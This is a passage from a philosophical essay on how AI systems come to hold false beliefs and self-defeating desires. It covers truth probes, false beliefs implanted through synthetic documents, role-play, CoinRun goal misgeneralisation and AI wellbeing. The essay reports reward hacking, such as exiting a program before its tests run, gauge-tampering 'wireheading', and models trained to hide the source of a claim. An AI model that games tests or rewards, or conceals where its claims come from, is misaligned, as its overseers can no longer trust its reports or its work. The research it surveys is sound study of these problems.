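Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights that the probe learns, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Researchers call w a *truth direction*.

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers that often separated true statements from false ones, but Levinstein and Herrmann found that the classifiers failed on statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark later found linear probes that also worked on new topics and sentence structures.

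Recent results are more mixed. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of four models with about 2 to 9 billion weights. They measured how often a probe scored a random true statement above a random false one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

In some early layers of the study's main model, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" scored about 0 on statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", getting them almost exactly backwards. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked well on both sets of statements.

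Probes did worse when the model had to count or calculate. In one layer, a probe trained on statements about how many of two cities were in a given country scored only 0.57 on statements about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82, so the layer did contain information that the first probe missed. A probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. These models were fairly small, and larger ones might give better results.

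These failures are especially a problem when we want to know whether a model has a false belief in one particular domain, because the probe may work where the model is usually right and fail in the domain we are asking about.

Even a successful probe may not have found what the model believes. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests whether truth can be predicted from the wording of the statements alone, and finds that it can be predicted little better than chance on most of the datasets. So the probes are probably using something the model has learned. But the model may have learned only how likely people are to write a statement, and people are often more likely to write true statements than false ones.

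The etiological view also requires the model to *use* the state. Li and colleagues (2023) made a model's answers more truthful by adjusting its activations along a truth direction, which suggests that whatever the probe found also influenced what the model said.

Probes of a model's internal states sometimes indicate a different answer from the one the model outputs. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites work by Orgad and colleagues showing that a model may encode the right answer while giving a wrong one. It would then be strange to say that the model believes the wrong answer. Orgad and colleagues also found that the signals they used to detect truth carried over poorly between datasets.

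### Playing Darwin

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used probes to study models playing historical people. Physicists in Darwin's time thought light travelled through an invisible substance called the luminiferous aether. A model playing Darwin will make the same claim, but may still represent it as false.

The researchers trained models to play 15 historical characters. They scaled each probe's readings so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. They also had the model assert one of the character's false beliefs, told it that many experts disagreed, and checked whether it defended the claim. They then asked questions whose answers depended on the claim.

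They compared two ways of training a character. One used 300 example answers. The other, Open Character Training, used a written description of the character's outlook and had the model describe itself as that character. They also tested models with *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, here giving bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in many other ways.

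The results for their largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, were:

| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The model trained on example answers identified itself as the character 98 per cent of the time, but it usually withdrew the character's false claims when challenged, often without dropping the role. It defended true claims 65 per cent of the time when the character would also have believed them. So the false claims were probably part of an act, and a model playing Darwin makes no error by its own standard when it says the aether exists.

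The case for false beliefs is stronger for the other two kinds of training, though the rows of the table aren't strictly comparable because the misaligned models answered questions about different claims. The shift of 0.28 is for claims that denied historical atrocities or praised those responsible.

The test might also create some of the beliefs it is supposed to measure. The researchers write the false claim into the model's answer before challenging it, and *Did you lie?* warns that supplying part of an answer can change what a model believes. This effect can't easily explain the differences between kinds of training, but it makes the individual percentages harder to interpret.

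### Implanting a false belief

A false belief is easier to test for if we know in advance what it would be. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant beliefs by training models on synthetic documents. To implant the belief that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F, they had a language model write 40,000 documents that treated this as true, such as textbooks and news articles. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on a mixture of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

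The researchers tested whether the model used the false fact in other tasks, kept asserting it when challenged, and represented it the same way as true facts it had learned. For example, they asked the cake model to write software for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance costs, which depend on how hot the ovens get.

Implanted facts did well on all three tests if they were reasonably plausible. The models generally used them in other tasks and kept to them when another model argued against them over four turns. In a smaller experiment with a different model, asking it to think longer made almost no difference. Models that were told a false fact in a prompt also used it, but they often gave it up under pressure. Ordinary truth probes also tended to classify the prompted facts as true, so probe results alone could have made them look like firm beliefs.

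Training worked less well for claims that contradicted basic science. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Perhaps the model believed the law only in some situations, or perhaps it had learned an odd way to solve problems without believing the law.

The researchers also trained probes specifically to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements. These detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have responded to that difference, so detection doesn't show that the model disbelieves a statement.

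*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found that an implanted view could pass tests like these and still not affect the model as expected. The paper studied *reward hacking*, getting a high score without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before the tests can run. Models that learn to reward hack can become misaligned more generally, but this broader misalignment mostly doesn't occur if they are told in a prompt during training that reward hacking is acceptable.

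Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. Afterwards, the model gave favourable answers about reward hacking and arguments for it in debates. But when it learned to reward hack, it became more misaligned than models that had not seen the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

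If the model had really believed that reward hacking was acceptable, we would expect the belief to have had some of the prompt's effect. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened an existing association between reward hacking and bad behaviour. Documents that created a new association between reward hacking and particular ethical views did steer what the model learned later. So a state can pass tests of belief without doing everything we would expect of a belief, especially when it has to override something the model already learned.

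Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model to treat any statement inside a special tag as true. They showed it documents about thousands of made-up facts, each preceded by a tag containing the relevant fact. They then put new false facts in the tag and counted how often the model acted on them without mentioning their source. The rate rose from 9 per cent before training to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts, and to 86 per cent after 10,000.

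The model gave up these facts more readily under pressure than models that had learned a single fact from documents. But when the researchers translated activations into text, words like "false" and "wrong" rarely appeared for this model, though they appeared often for the original model.

They also tried rewarding the model for acting on the facts without citing the tag. This improved its scores on some tests, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that the training makes the tests harder to trust, because a model that has learned to hide the source of a claim will look more like one that believes it.

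### Why it is hard to say what a model believes

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe several of these problems. To test a deception detector, researchers need examples in which a model is clearly trying to make someone believe something false. To identify such examples, they need to know what the model believes and wants.

It can be hard to tell a belief from a trained reflex. Suppose engineers train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. The model has probably just learned to respond to the name, though it may seem to be deceiving her. Smith and colleagues compare the model to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door.

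The same approach can help identify false beliefs. If the cake model repeated "450°F" only when someone mentioned cakes, a reflex would explain it. But the model also used the temperature in bakery budgets and oven software, which a belief explains better. The model could still have learned several reflexes instead.

Another difficulty is that a prompt may change what a model believes. A model that says opposite things in two conversations need not be lying in either. Sutradhar and Roger's model might believe a false fact only while the tag is present. People don't usually gain and lose beliefs this way, and it's unclear whether we should call such a short-lived state a belief.

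Testing can also make it hard to tell when a belief began. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers tried to find out which secret value a model had settled on by asking about it later. The model may not have settled on any value before it was asked, so its answers may show only which value it favours when asked.

These are reasons to use several tests together, and to be more confident when the tests agree. A model that states a falsehood consistently, relies on it in unrelated tasks, defends it and represents it as true is more likely to believe it than a model that passes only one of these tests. The evidence seems to suggest that most hallucinations about obscure facts are guesses rather than false beliefs.

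### Is an implanted falsehood a malfunction?

Suppose the cake model does have a belief about baking. Training kept the new state because it greatly helped the model predict documents that gave the temperature as 450°F. On the etiological view, one could argue that the state means only that *these documents* give the temperature as 450°F. The state would then be true, and nothing would have gone wrong.

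One of Slocum and colleagues' results gives this interpretation some support. They found that a probe that could detect implanted falsehoods relied partly on features associated with hypothetical scenarios. Perhaps the model represents some implanted facts as true in an imagined world.

But the model already had many states about temperatures before it saw these documents. It used them to answer questions, write recipes and do calculations, and its earlier training had probably rewarded it for getting such things right. The model uses the new state in the same ways. If it uses the state to set a real oven, the cake will come out well only if cakes do bake best at 450°F. On Millikan's theory, this is a good reason to think the state is about cakes and is false.

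I think this is the better interpretation for facts that the model uses in the same way as its ordinary knowledge.

 This interpretation is weaker for the inverse cube law, which the model uses to solve problems but rejects when it criticises a text.

Even if the cake belief is false, it differs from K, which was usually right. The cake belief has never been right anywhere, and it gets its content from the other states around it. It is more like a belief that a student picks up from a misprint in a textbook. Nothing is wrong with the student, whose habit of believing textbooks usually works well. If the cake model has a similar habit, that habit resembles K, and the false belief comes from a mismatch between an intact way of learning and some unusual documents.

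It is harder to argue that Sutradhar and Roger's model has false beliefs. It learned to rely on the tag because the tag matched the document that followed, and most of those documents were about things that weren't true. So its internal state may represent only that the text will treat the statement as true, a prediction that was correct throughout training.

A different experiment could make the case stronger. Suppose the tag gave the best temperature for baking each cake, and the model earned its reward according to how the cake turned out. If the tag was nearly always right, the model would learn to rely on it because it was right about cakes. If an engineer then put 450°F in the tag for a cake that needs 350°F, the model would burn the cake, and we would have much better reason to say that it had a false belief about the temperature.

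## How can a desire produce behaviour that works against what is desired?

At a site with a distant dock, D keeps sending the robot on trips that drain its battery. If D is a desire for a fuller battery, it regularly brings about the opposite of what the robot wants. This is stranger than a false belief, because we accept that beliefs can be false but normally expect a desire to push its owner towards the thing desired.

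If a desire were just a disposition to bring something about, D at this site would be a desire for an empty battery. On Robert Stalnaker's more careful definition, which *AI Wellbeing* quotes, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about *if one's beliefs were true*. This explains how a shipwrecked sailor who drinks seawater can desire to quench his thirst, since the water would quench it if his beliefs about it were true. The definition doesn't help with D, because the robot has no belief about how much charge a trip uses. Correcting the beliefs it does have would leave its battery just as flat.

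D still *tends* to fill the battery, since most docks are near, and a defender of Stalnaker could say that this tendency makes D a desire for charge. But if the company moved every robot to a site with a distant dock, D would tend to empty batteries. The defender would then have to say that the robots had stopped wanting charge and started wanting the opposite, although nothing inside them had changed. It is more natural to say that they still want charge but no longer get it.

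On the etiological view, D can produce behaviour that works against what it is a desire for, because its content and its behaviour depend on different things. Its content depends on what trips to the dock did during training, while its behaviour depends on the robot's present weights and on where the dock is. The behaviour usually achieves what is desired, because a state that never did so would not have survived training, but nothing guarantees that it will at every site.

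The same distinction between what a state does and what it is for handles a counterexample to action-based theories of desire that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Dennis Stampe. A nervous tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make her double-fault, and the belief makes her serve that way. If desires are identified only by what they dispose people to do, her belief counts as a desire to double-fault. But causing double faults isn't what such beliefs are for. Likewise, D drains the battery at some sites, but that isn't what D is for.

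### What D is worth

D survived training because most of its trips worked. A trip gains the robot 7 points if the dock is near and costs it 4 if the dock is distant. Suppose that 5 per cent of the trips in training are to distant docks, and that a point of charge is worth the same amount of delivery work everywhere. The average gain per trip is

$$0.95 \times 7 - 0.05 \times 4 = 6.45$$

D goes on paying until distant docks account for 7/11 of the trips, or about 64 per cent.

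Results at the distant sites are much worse than the average. If each leg of the journey uses 7 points, a robot that starts with 50 makes 11 round trips, gets down to 6 points, and runs out on its twelfth trip to the dock. A robot without D could have spent those 50 points delivering parcels.

A better version of D would make the robot charge for longer at distant docks. The dock adds 10 points in 15 minutes, so the robot would break even on a distant trip after 21 minutes of charging and have a net gain of 6 points after half an hour. But charging for half an hour only at distant docks would raise the average over all trips by just 0.5 points, to 6.95. If the robot couldn't tell the docks apart, it would have to spend an extra 15 minutes at every dock when it could have been working.

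### Charge or docking?

If D were a desire to be at the dock, it would not be self-defeating, because the robot would satisfy it 11 times before its battery ran out.

Docking and charging happened together throughout training, but docking helped D survive only because it charged the battery. If the docks had had no power, each trip would have used charge without restoring any, and training would have weakened D. Charging would have been useful however the robot did it, so if the robot could have charged by parking on a mat in the corridor, a tendency to park there would have served just as well.

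This argument may prove too much. Deliveries explain why charging was worth doing, so the argument could also imply that D is a desire for deliveries. In *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, Papineau faces the same question about people. He thinks evolution gave us more immediate aims because aiming directly at passing on our genes would overtax our brains. The evidence is that people keep eating chocolate after they learn that it only makes them fat, which a creature that cared only about its genes would not do.

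D seems better read as a desire for charge than for deliveries or docking, because its history and its trigger both support this. It switches on whenever the battery falls to 50, even at night when there are no parcels, which suggests that it isn't a desire for deliveries. It responds to the battery and not to how long the robot has been away from the dock, which counts against docking. But the robot leaves the dock after 15 minutes whatever the battery level, so D is at best a crude desire for charge.

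A slightly different history might not have settled what D is a desire for. Suppose the makers also wanted robots out of people's way, and rewarded every minute at the dock for that reason. Each successful trip would then have charged the battery and cleared the corridor, and either benefit alone would have been enough to preserve D. Nothing in that history would make D a desire for charge rather than for being out of the way. We could call it a desire for both, in which case a trip to a distant dock would half satisfy it, or we could accept that its content is indeterminate.

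What D is a desire for can also change over time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a penguin's flippers no longer have the function of flight, although its ancestors' forelimbs did, so some philosophers count only recent selection when they assign functions. If the makers cut the power to the docks but kept training the robots to park there, D would eventually become a desire to be out of the way.

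### Four robots with flat batteries

Several different faults could strand a robot between its desk and a distant dock, and only one of them is a desire that works against what is desired.

The most common explanation of self-defeating action in people is a false belief. The same can happen in a robot that plans its trips using a map. Suppose the map still shows the dock where it stood last year, 20 metres away. The robot calculates that it will gain 7 points from the trip, but it loses 4. Its desire for charge is sound, and it will stop making the trip as soon as someone corrects the map.

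Correcting the map would not help the robot with D, because D doesn't use a map. Papineau contrasts people with insects, which have many hard-wired routines that serve short-term needs but can hardly adjust them to new information. D is closer to the insect case. It is a desire for charge with a built-in way of getting it, which fails at distant docks. To fix it, an engineer would have to change the routine, for example by lengthening the stay.

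A robot might also drain its battery while getting what it wants. If its makers had rewarded docking for its own sake, the robot would want to be at the dock, and its trips there would satisfy that desire even as they emptied the battery. This would disappoint the makers, but the robot would have made no mistake by its own standard.

Finally, suppose a robot's makers reward it for the reading on its battery gauge, and the gauge has a loose contact. During training, the robot learns that braking sharply makes the gauge jump to 100. It then brakes sharply again and again until the battery is flat. The robot is pursuing the gauge reading, which its makers intended as a measure of success. Researchers often call this *wireheading*, after experiments in which animals could stimulate the reward centres of their own brains.

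All four robots look much the same from a distance. To tell them apart, we have to change something, such as the map, the charging time or the gauge, and see whether their behaviour changes.

### The agents that ran past the coin

*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a system learns a goal that matches the intended one only in training, then competently pursues it in new conditions. In the classic demonstration, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Touching the coin earns 10 points and ends the level, and nothing else earns points. The agents trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

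The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with the same amount of training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels. The agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. A crude program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50 per cent, because the coin is often in the way. The difference of 3.63 points may just reflect the trained agent's greater skill at staying alive. In one level, the agent reached the far wall and kept jumping against it indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind the agent.

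Langosco and colleagues compared their agents with a simulated one that treated the coin as invisible. Their agents missed the coin somewhat less often, so the coin may have attracted them slightly.

Placing the coin in a random position in just 2 per cent of the training levels made agents much more likely to go for it, and more variation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports an independent replication in which the coin appeared anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level. The resulting agent found coins anywhere in the level.

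It's surprising that 2 per cent is enough. If an agent that always runs right still hits about half of the randomly placed coins, it would lose only about 1 per cent of its reward by ignoring the coin. D survives even though 5 per cent of its trips fail. But we can't predict from average performance whether a state will survive unless we also know the alternatives. The CoinRun agents could see the coin and reach it with very little extra effort, so training could easily improve their behaviour. D can persist only if the robot has no similarly easy way to tell a distant dock from a near one.

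Langosco and colleagues' maze experiments suggest that 2 per cent isn't a general rule. They trained agents to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and the agents still went there after the cheese had moved. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner, the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

### Did the agents want the coin?

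Running right, reaching the wall and getting the coin always went together in the original training levels, so Langosco and colleagues ran two further tests to separate them.

Their agents had an *actor*, which chose the moves, and a *critic*, which estimated how much reward was still to come and helped to train the actor. The researchers showed the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They also built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor went straight through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall.

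The agents' behaviour suggests that they wanted to go right, while the critic's estimates suggest that they wanted to be at the wall. Neither test suggests that they wanted the coin.

The etiological view has some trouble with this result. The reasoning that made D a desire for charge implies that the agents *did* want the coin. Running right earned reward only because the coin was there, just as docking helped only because it charged the battery. Like the robot with D, the agents would have been pursuing what they wanted by a built-in routine, which failed when the coin moved. But if we reasoned this way every time, trained agents would always want whatever their reward depended on. Goal misgeneralisation would be impossible by definition, and every apparent example of it would count as a failure of means.

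A defender could require something in the agent to be sensitive to what it supposedly wants. D meets this requirement, because the battery level switches it on. The CoinRun agents seem not to, because the coin made so little difference to either the critic or the actor. Millikan argues similarly when she denies that a frog's state is about uninfected flies. But a frog's eye doesn't respond to nutritional value either, and she still says that the state is about food. Someone who rules out the coin on these grounds needs to explain why food is different. Papineau could more easily deny that the agents wanted the coin, since running right is the more immediate effect.

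Perhaps these agents' training history leaves open what they wanted. The history is clearer for agents trained with coins in varied places, because running right without touching the coin earned them nothing, and touching it earned 10 points wherever it was. But those agents do go and get the coin, so the variation that would make it clear that an agent wants the coin also tends to remove the mistake. For an agent to be plainly self-defeating, its training must be varied enough to determine what it wants, but still leave some domain where its way of getting what it wants fails. D's training was like this, because it included both near and distant docks.

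Armstrong and colleagues let a person settle the ambiguity. Their company's proprietary algorithm compared the training levels with some unrewarded experience of the new levels and produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at two images. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels. A version that pursued the average of both goals, without asking anyone, got it in 65.42 per cent. The company was testing its own product on a single game, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the method works elsewhere. But in this case the original training lacked only a little information, since one choice between two images supplied it.

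Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues looks more like D. An agent in a maze collected keys to open chests, and was rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but in the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, and occasionally wasted the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed what it was carrying. Training reduced the value of a reward by 0.1 per cent for each time step of delay, so a 100-step detour for a useless key would reduce the value of the next chest by nearly 10 per cent.

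This agent arguably wanted open chests and had a routine for getting them that continued after it stopped being useful. We could also say that it simply wanted keys, but it was sensitive to chests as well, and collecting keys had helped only because keys opened them.

Langosco and colleagues' own definition doesn't distinguish these possibilities, because it identifies an agent's goal from its behaviour. They compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. One is that it was heading for some goal, and the other is that it was responding in fixed ways to whatever was in front of it. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when reward is low but

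$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) > p_{\text{device}}(\tau)$$

on average, so that the path looks more like the pursuit of a goal. In a simple grid, this test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a path that wandered at random after a change of starting point. The test is good at separating competence from confusion. But D's trips to a distant dock would pass it easily, with the dock as the goal, so it would count a failing routine as an unintended desire.

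### Getting the reward without doing the task

The CoinRun agents scored badly when the coin moved. Langosco and colleagues use this low score to distinguish goal misgeneralisation from the results of a badly designed reward, where a system gets a high score for doing something its designers didn't intend. Reward hacking falls in the second category. In one of the tricks in Jose and Stastny's work on language models, a program exits before its tests can run and earns full marks without doing what the tests were meant to check.

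Whether such a model has gone wrong by its own standard depends on when the cheating began. Suppose it solves 90 programming tasks honestly in training, cheats on another 10, and earns full reward on all 100. A report that the tests passed explains all 100 rewards, whereas working code explains only 90. On the etiological view, there is a good case that any desire this training produced is a desire for the report, which cheating satisfies.

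Suppose that the model never cheated in training and discovers the trick afterwards. During training, working code always produced the passing report, and the report produced the reward. Papineau's preference for the most immediate effect would make this a desire for working code. The cheat would then defeat the desire, much as tampering with the bathroom scales would defeat someone's desire to be fit. If the model believed that a passing report meant the code worked, that false belief would be enough to explain the mistake.

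*Reward hacking* therefore covers at least two situations, and we can't tell which one we have from a high score alone. The model may also have no desire for the reward at all. Exiting early could be a habit that training strengthened, just as D is a habit of going to the dock.

Some desires may be easier than others to satisfy without achieving what is desired. *Desire homuncularism*, which builds on late work by Daniel Dennett, compares a company whose only aim is profit with a club of volunteers. Someone could satisfy the company's aim, in a sense, by changing the numbers in a spreadsheet. To fool the club, he would have to fool every member, and they joined for different reasons. The robot with the loose gauge is like the company. If it also registered how strongly its motors were pulling and the time since its last charge, a false reading of 100 would conflict with two other signals.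 The comparison suggests why a desire that depends on a single signal is easy to satisfy in this way, but it is only an analogy, and a robot could still learn to falsify all three signals.

### When more reasoning makes answers worse

Developers commonly train language models to reason in writing before they answer, and reward them for correct answers. If this gives a model a desire to answer correctly, it usually satisfies that desire by reasoning at length. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes a model's answers less accurate.

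One task was to count two things, so the answer was always 2. A question might begin with "You have an apple and an orange" and end with "How many fruits do you have?" Between these two parts, the researchers inserted up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, or snippets of computer code. They made 2,500 questions with each kind of distraction.

With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right about the questions with probabilities. As its reasoning got longer, its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent on these questions, and to about 80 per cent when the distraction was code. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 to 30 per cent when there were five distracting statements about numbers. OpenAI's o3 was steadier on those questions, and in one version of the code task it improved with longer reasoning.

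These results don't all show that longer reasoning *causes* mistakes. In one set-up, the researchers asked for different amounts of reasoning. In the other, they let the model reason freely, sampled five answers to each question, and ranked them by the length of their reasoning. R1's large drop appeared only in the second set-up. Its reasoning may have run longer because it had already gone wrong, as people's does when they are confused. Opus 4 did worse with longer reasoning in both set-ups, which is stronger evidence that the length itself caused the mistakes.

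The models' written reasoning gives some idea of what went wrong. They got distracted by irrelevant details, considered the simple answer, and then went back to those details. They also tried to use every piece of information in the question, which is sensible when most questions contain only what is needed. Longer reasoning did no harm on standard arithmetic tests.

This looks like D, because the model has a routine that usually leads to the right answer but fails on one kind of question. If longer reasoning raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on hard problems and lowered it by 12 on distracting questions like these, it would improve overall accuracy until distracting questions made up 62.5 per cent of the total. The 20 is invented, but developers train models to reason because the gains elsewhere are substantial.

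Other results in the same paper are better explained by a false belief. The researchers also framed the counting questions to look like famous paradoxes. In the set-up that controlled the amount of reasoning, o3 did better on these questions when they contained more distractions. Gema and colleagues think o3 took the familiar framing as a sign of a hard problem, and that the added distractions made the framing harder to recognise. If so, o3 was trying to answer correctly but was wrong about what kind of question it faced.

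A task about predicting grades seems similar. With more reasoning, some models shifted from relying on sensible assumptions to relying on plausible but misleading features of the data. A few worked examples largely corrected this, much as a new map corrects the robot that was using an old one.

Work on models that process sound suggests that training can repair a failing routine of this kind. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that an untrained model's performance collapsed when it reasoned for longer, and that a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning got no clear benefit from longer reasoning. When the researchers rewarded the quality of the reasoning as well as the answer, accuracy rose with longer reasoning to a peak of 76.5 per cent. When they also penalised needless reasoning, accuracy peaked at 77.1 per cent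 with chains of only about 35 to 40 tokens, or fragments of text. The penalty barely improved accuracy, but the main result supports the idea that the fault lay in how the models had learned to reason, not in what they were trying to do.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the tasks are questions with short answers, so the results may not carry over to newer models or to agents that work for hours. Gema and colleagues also chose their tasks to find failures, so their results show that a usually helpful routine can become self-defeating, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

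### Does a self-defeating desire harm its owner?

Frustrated desires explain behaviour, but they might also be bad for the system that has them. In *AI Wellbeing*, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that some existing AI systems have wellbeing, and one of their arguments depends on desire. On the desire-satisfaction theory, which they describe as perhaps the most popular theory of wellbeing, a life goes well to the extent that its owner gets what it wants, so if language agents have desires, their lives can go better or worse.

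Suppose this is right and applies to the delivery robot. If D is a desire for charge, each trip to a distant dock leaves the robot further from what it wants, which is bad for it. The harm comes from the frustration of the desire, not from the self-defeat as such. A thief who drained 4 points from the battery would harm the robot just as much. But the thief might go away, whereas the robot's own efforts to get charge will use up all the charge it has. If it also wants to deliver parcels, that desire will be frustrated too.

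If D is a desire to be at the dock, the same day goes well, because the robot satisfies its desire 11 times before the battery dies. Similarly, the agent that jumps at the end wall is either getting what it wants repeatedly or failing to get it for as long as the game lasts. So if a system's history doesn't determine what it desires, it also doesn't determine whether the system is doing well or badly. The same question applies to the robot with the loose gauge. If it wants a full battery, sharp braking gives it only the appearance of success, like the machine in a well-known thought experiment that gives people any pleasure they choose while their desires about the real world go unfulfilled.

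D also may not be the right sort of desire to count towards wellbeing. Many philosophers think that satisfying a compulsion doesn't make a person better off. *AI Wellbeing* mentions Warren Quinn's example of a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he sees. It isn't obvious that his life improves with each radio he turns on. Chris Heathwood therefore distinguishes being disposed to pursue something from being *genuinely attracted* to it, and holds that only genuine attraction matters for wellbeing.

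Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a language agent is genuinely attracted to an action if it became disposed to perform the action by reasoning about how to achieve its basic goals, rather than through addiction or rote habit. By this test, the robot with the out-of-date map is genuinely attracted to its trip to the dock because it planned the trip to recharge, but the robot with D isn't, because it goes to the dock by routine.

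But the test is about actions, and a basic goal can't come from reasoning about how to achieve another goal. So D's *trips* could be mere habit while the desire for charge behind them is genuine. Completing a trip would then not benefit the robot, though losing charge would still be bad for it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also describe compulsion as a desire system working abnormally, as when a drug takes it over. Nothing has taken over D, which came from ordinary training and works as training left it, even when the dock is far away.

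Some theories of wellbeing count only the desires a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts. On these theories, someone who wants cherry pie but doesn't know she is allergic to cherries gains nothing by eating it. A fully informed version of the robot would advise against the trip to the distant dock but would presumably still recommend wanting charge, so on these theories too, the problem is with the trips.

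Other philosophers doubt that a robot like this could have the right kind of desire. *Desire homuncularism* argues that real caring must be built from parts that themselves care in simpler ways, and that systems such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, seem to lack it. A single state tied to a single routine would be an even worse candidate for real caring. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* is more permissive. It rejects several existing accounts of genuine desire because they give the wrong answers about particular cases, and proposes two others. Both imply that AI systems can have genuine desires if they can have desires at all.

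In *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, Veit objects to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini that we should still treat consciousness, or more exactly sentience, as a requirement for welfare. If he is right and the robot feels nothing, D can fail by the robot's own standard without being bad for the robot. Similarly, a tree's roots fail at their function when they grow away from water, but most people don't think the tree has a frustrated desire.

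If the robot has a welfare, its makers would need to know what D is a desire for before they repaired it. If D is a desire for charge, charging for half an hour would give the robot what it wants. Shutting the robot out of the distant dock would also save its battery, but if D is a desire to be at the dock, this would frustrate that desire every time D switched on.

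## Why does further training or experience not remove the faulty state?

An engineer who finds that the robot drives into glass can retrain it. If its weights kept changing during ordinary work, the robot might even correct itself, since every crash is evidence against K. But a false belief or a self-defeating desire can survive a good deal of further training, for at least five reasons. Each reason calls for a different remedy, and how a state survives also affects what it is about.

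### No error signal

Most systems stop learning once people start using them. A robot with fixed weights can hit the same glass wall a thousand times and still have the same K. Retraining won't help if the buildings used for it all have solid walls, because K works there and so training doesn't correct it.

Even training in the faulty domain may supply no signal. In GRPO, a popular reinforcement-learning method for language models, the model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt counts as good or bad only in comparison with the others:

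$$A_i = r_i - \bar r$$

Here r_i is the reward for one attempt and r̄ is the average for the group. (The standard version also divides by the spread of the rewards.) Training makes an attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the delivery robot learns this way and drives into a glass wall on all four attempts. Each reward is −3 and the average is also −3, so every A is 0 and the robot learns nothing from the crashes. If it happens to stop on one attempt and gets a reward of 0, the average is −2.25, so A is 2.25 for the stop and −0.75 for each crash. K is therefore more likely to persist when the robot fails every time than when it fails three times in four.

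*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) measured how often a group of attempts gives no training signal when answers are scored only as right or wrong. In one run with four attempts per problem, all four failed in 54.75 per cent of 800 groups and all four succeeded in 14.5 per cent, so about 69 per cent of groups gave no signal. The figure would have been 32 per cent if every problem had the same 25 per cent chance of success. A simple fix raised the success rate on a first attempt by 11.9 percentage points, but raised the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts by only 2.2 points. The fix mostly helped the model find answers it could already find sometimes, so it is little help in a domain where the model never succeeds.

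### A cue that works well enough

Suppose glass has a faint reflection that the robot could learn to use. K may prevent it from doing so. When a network learns to classify images, each example changes the weights by an amount roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network already gives to the right answer. Once K has raised p from 0.5 to 0.99 in ordinary corridors, each corridor changes the weights one fiftieth as much as before, so the robot can learn almost nothing about a better cue from those examples.

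*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this *gradient starvation* after finding that common features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) illustrates this with a simple network trained to separate two groups of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate them, the network used both coordinates. The researchers then moved the points slightly so that horizontal position alone was enough, and the network ignored vertical position. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard ways of discouraging overfitting didn't change this.

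In other cases starvation may only delay learning. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) analyses transformers, the networks behind most language models, and writes the gradient near a good solution as

$$g = \sum_k \lambda_k \,(v_k \cdot e)\, v_k$$

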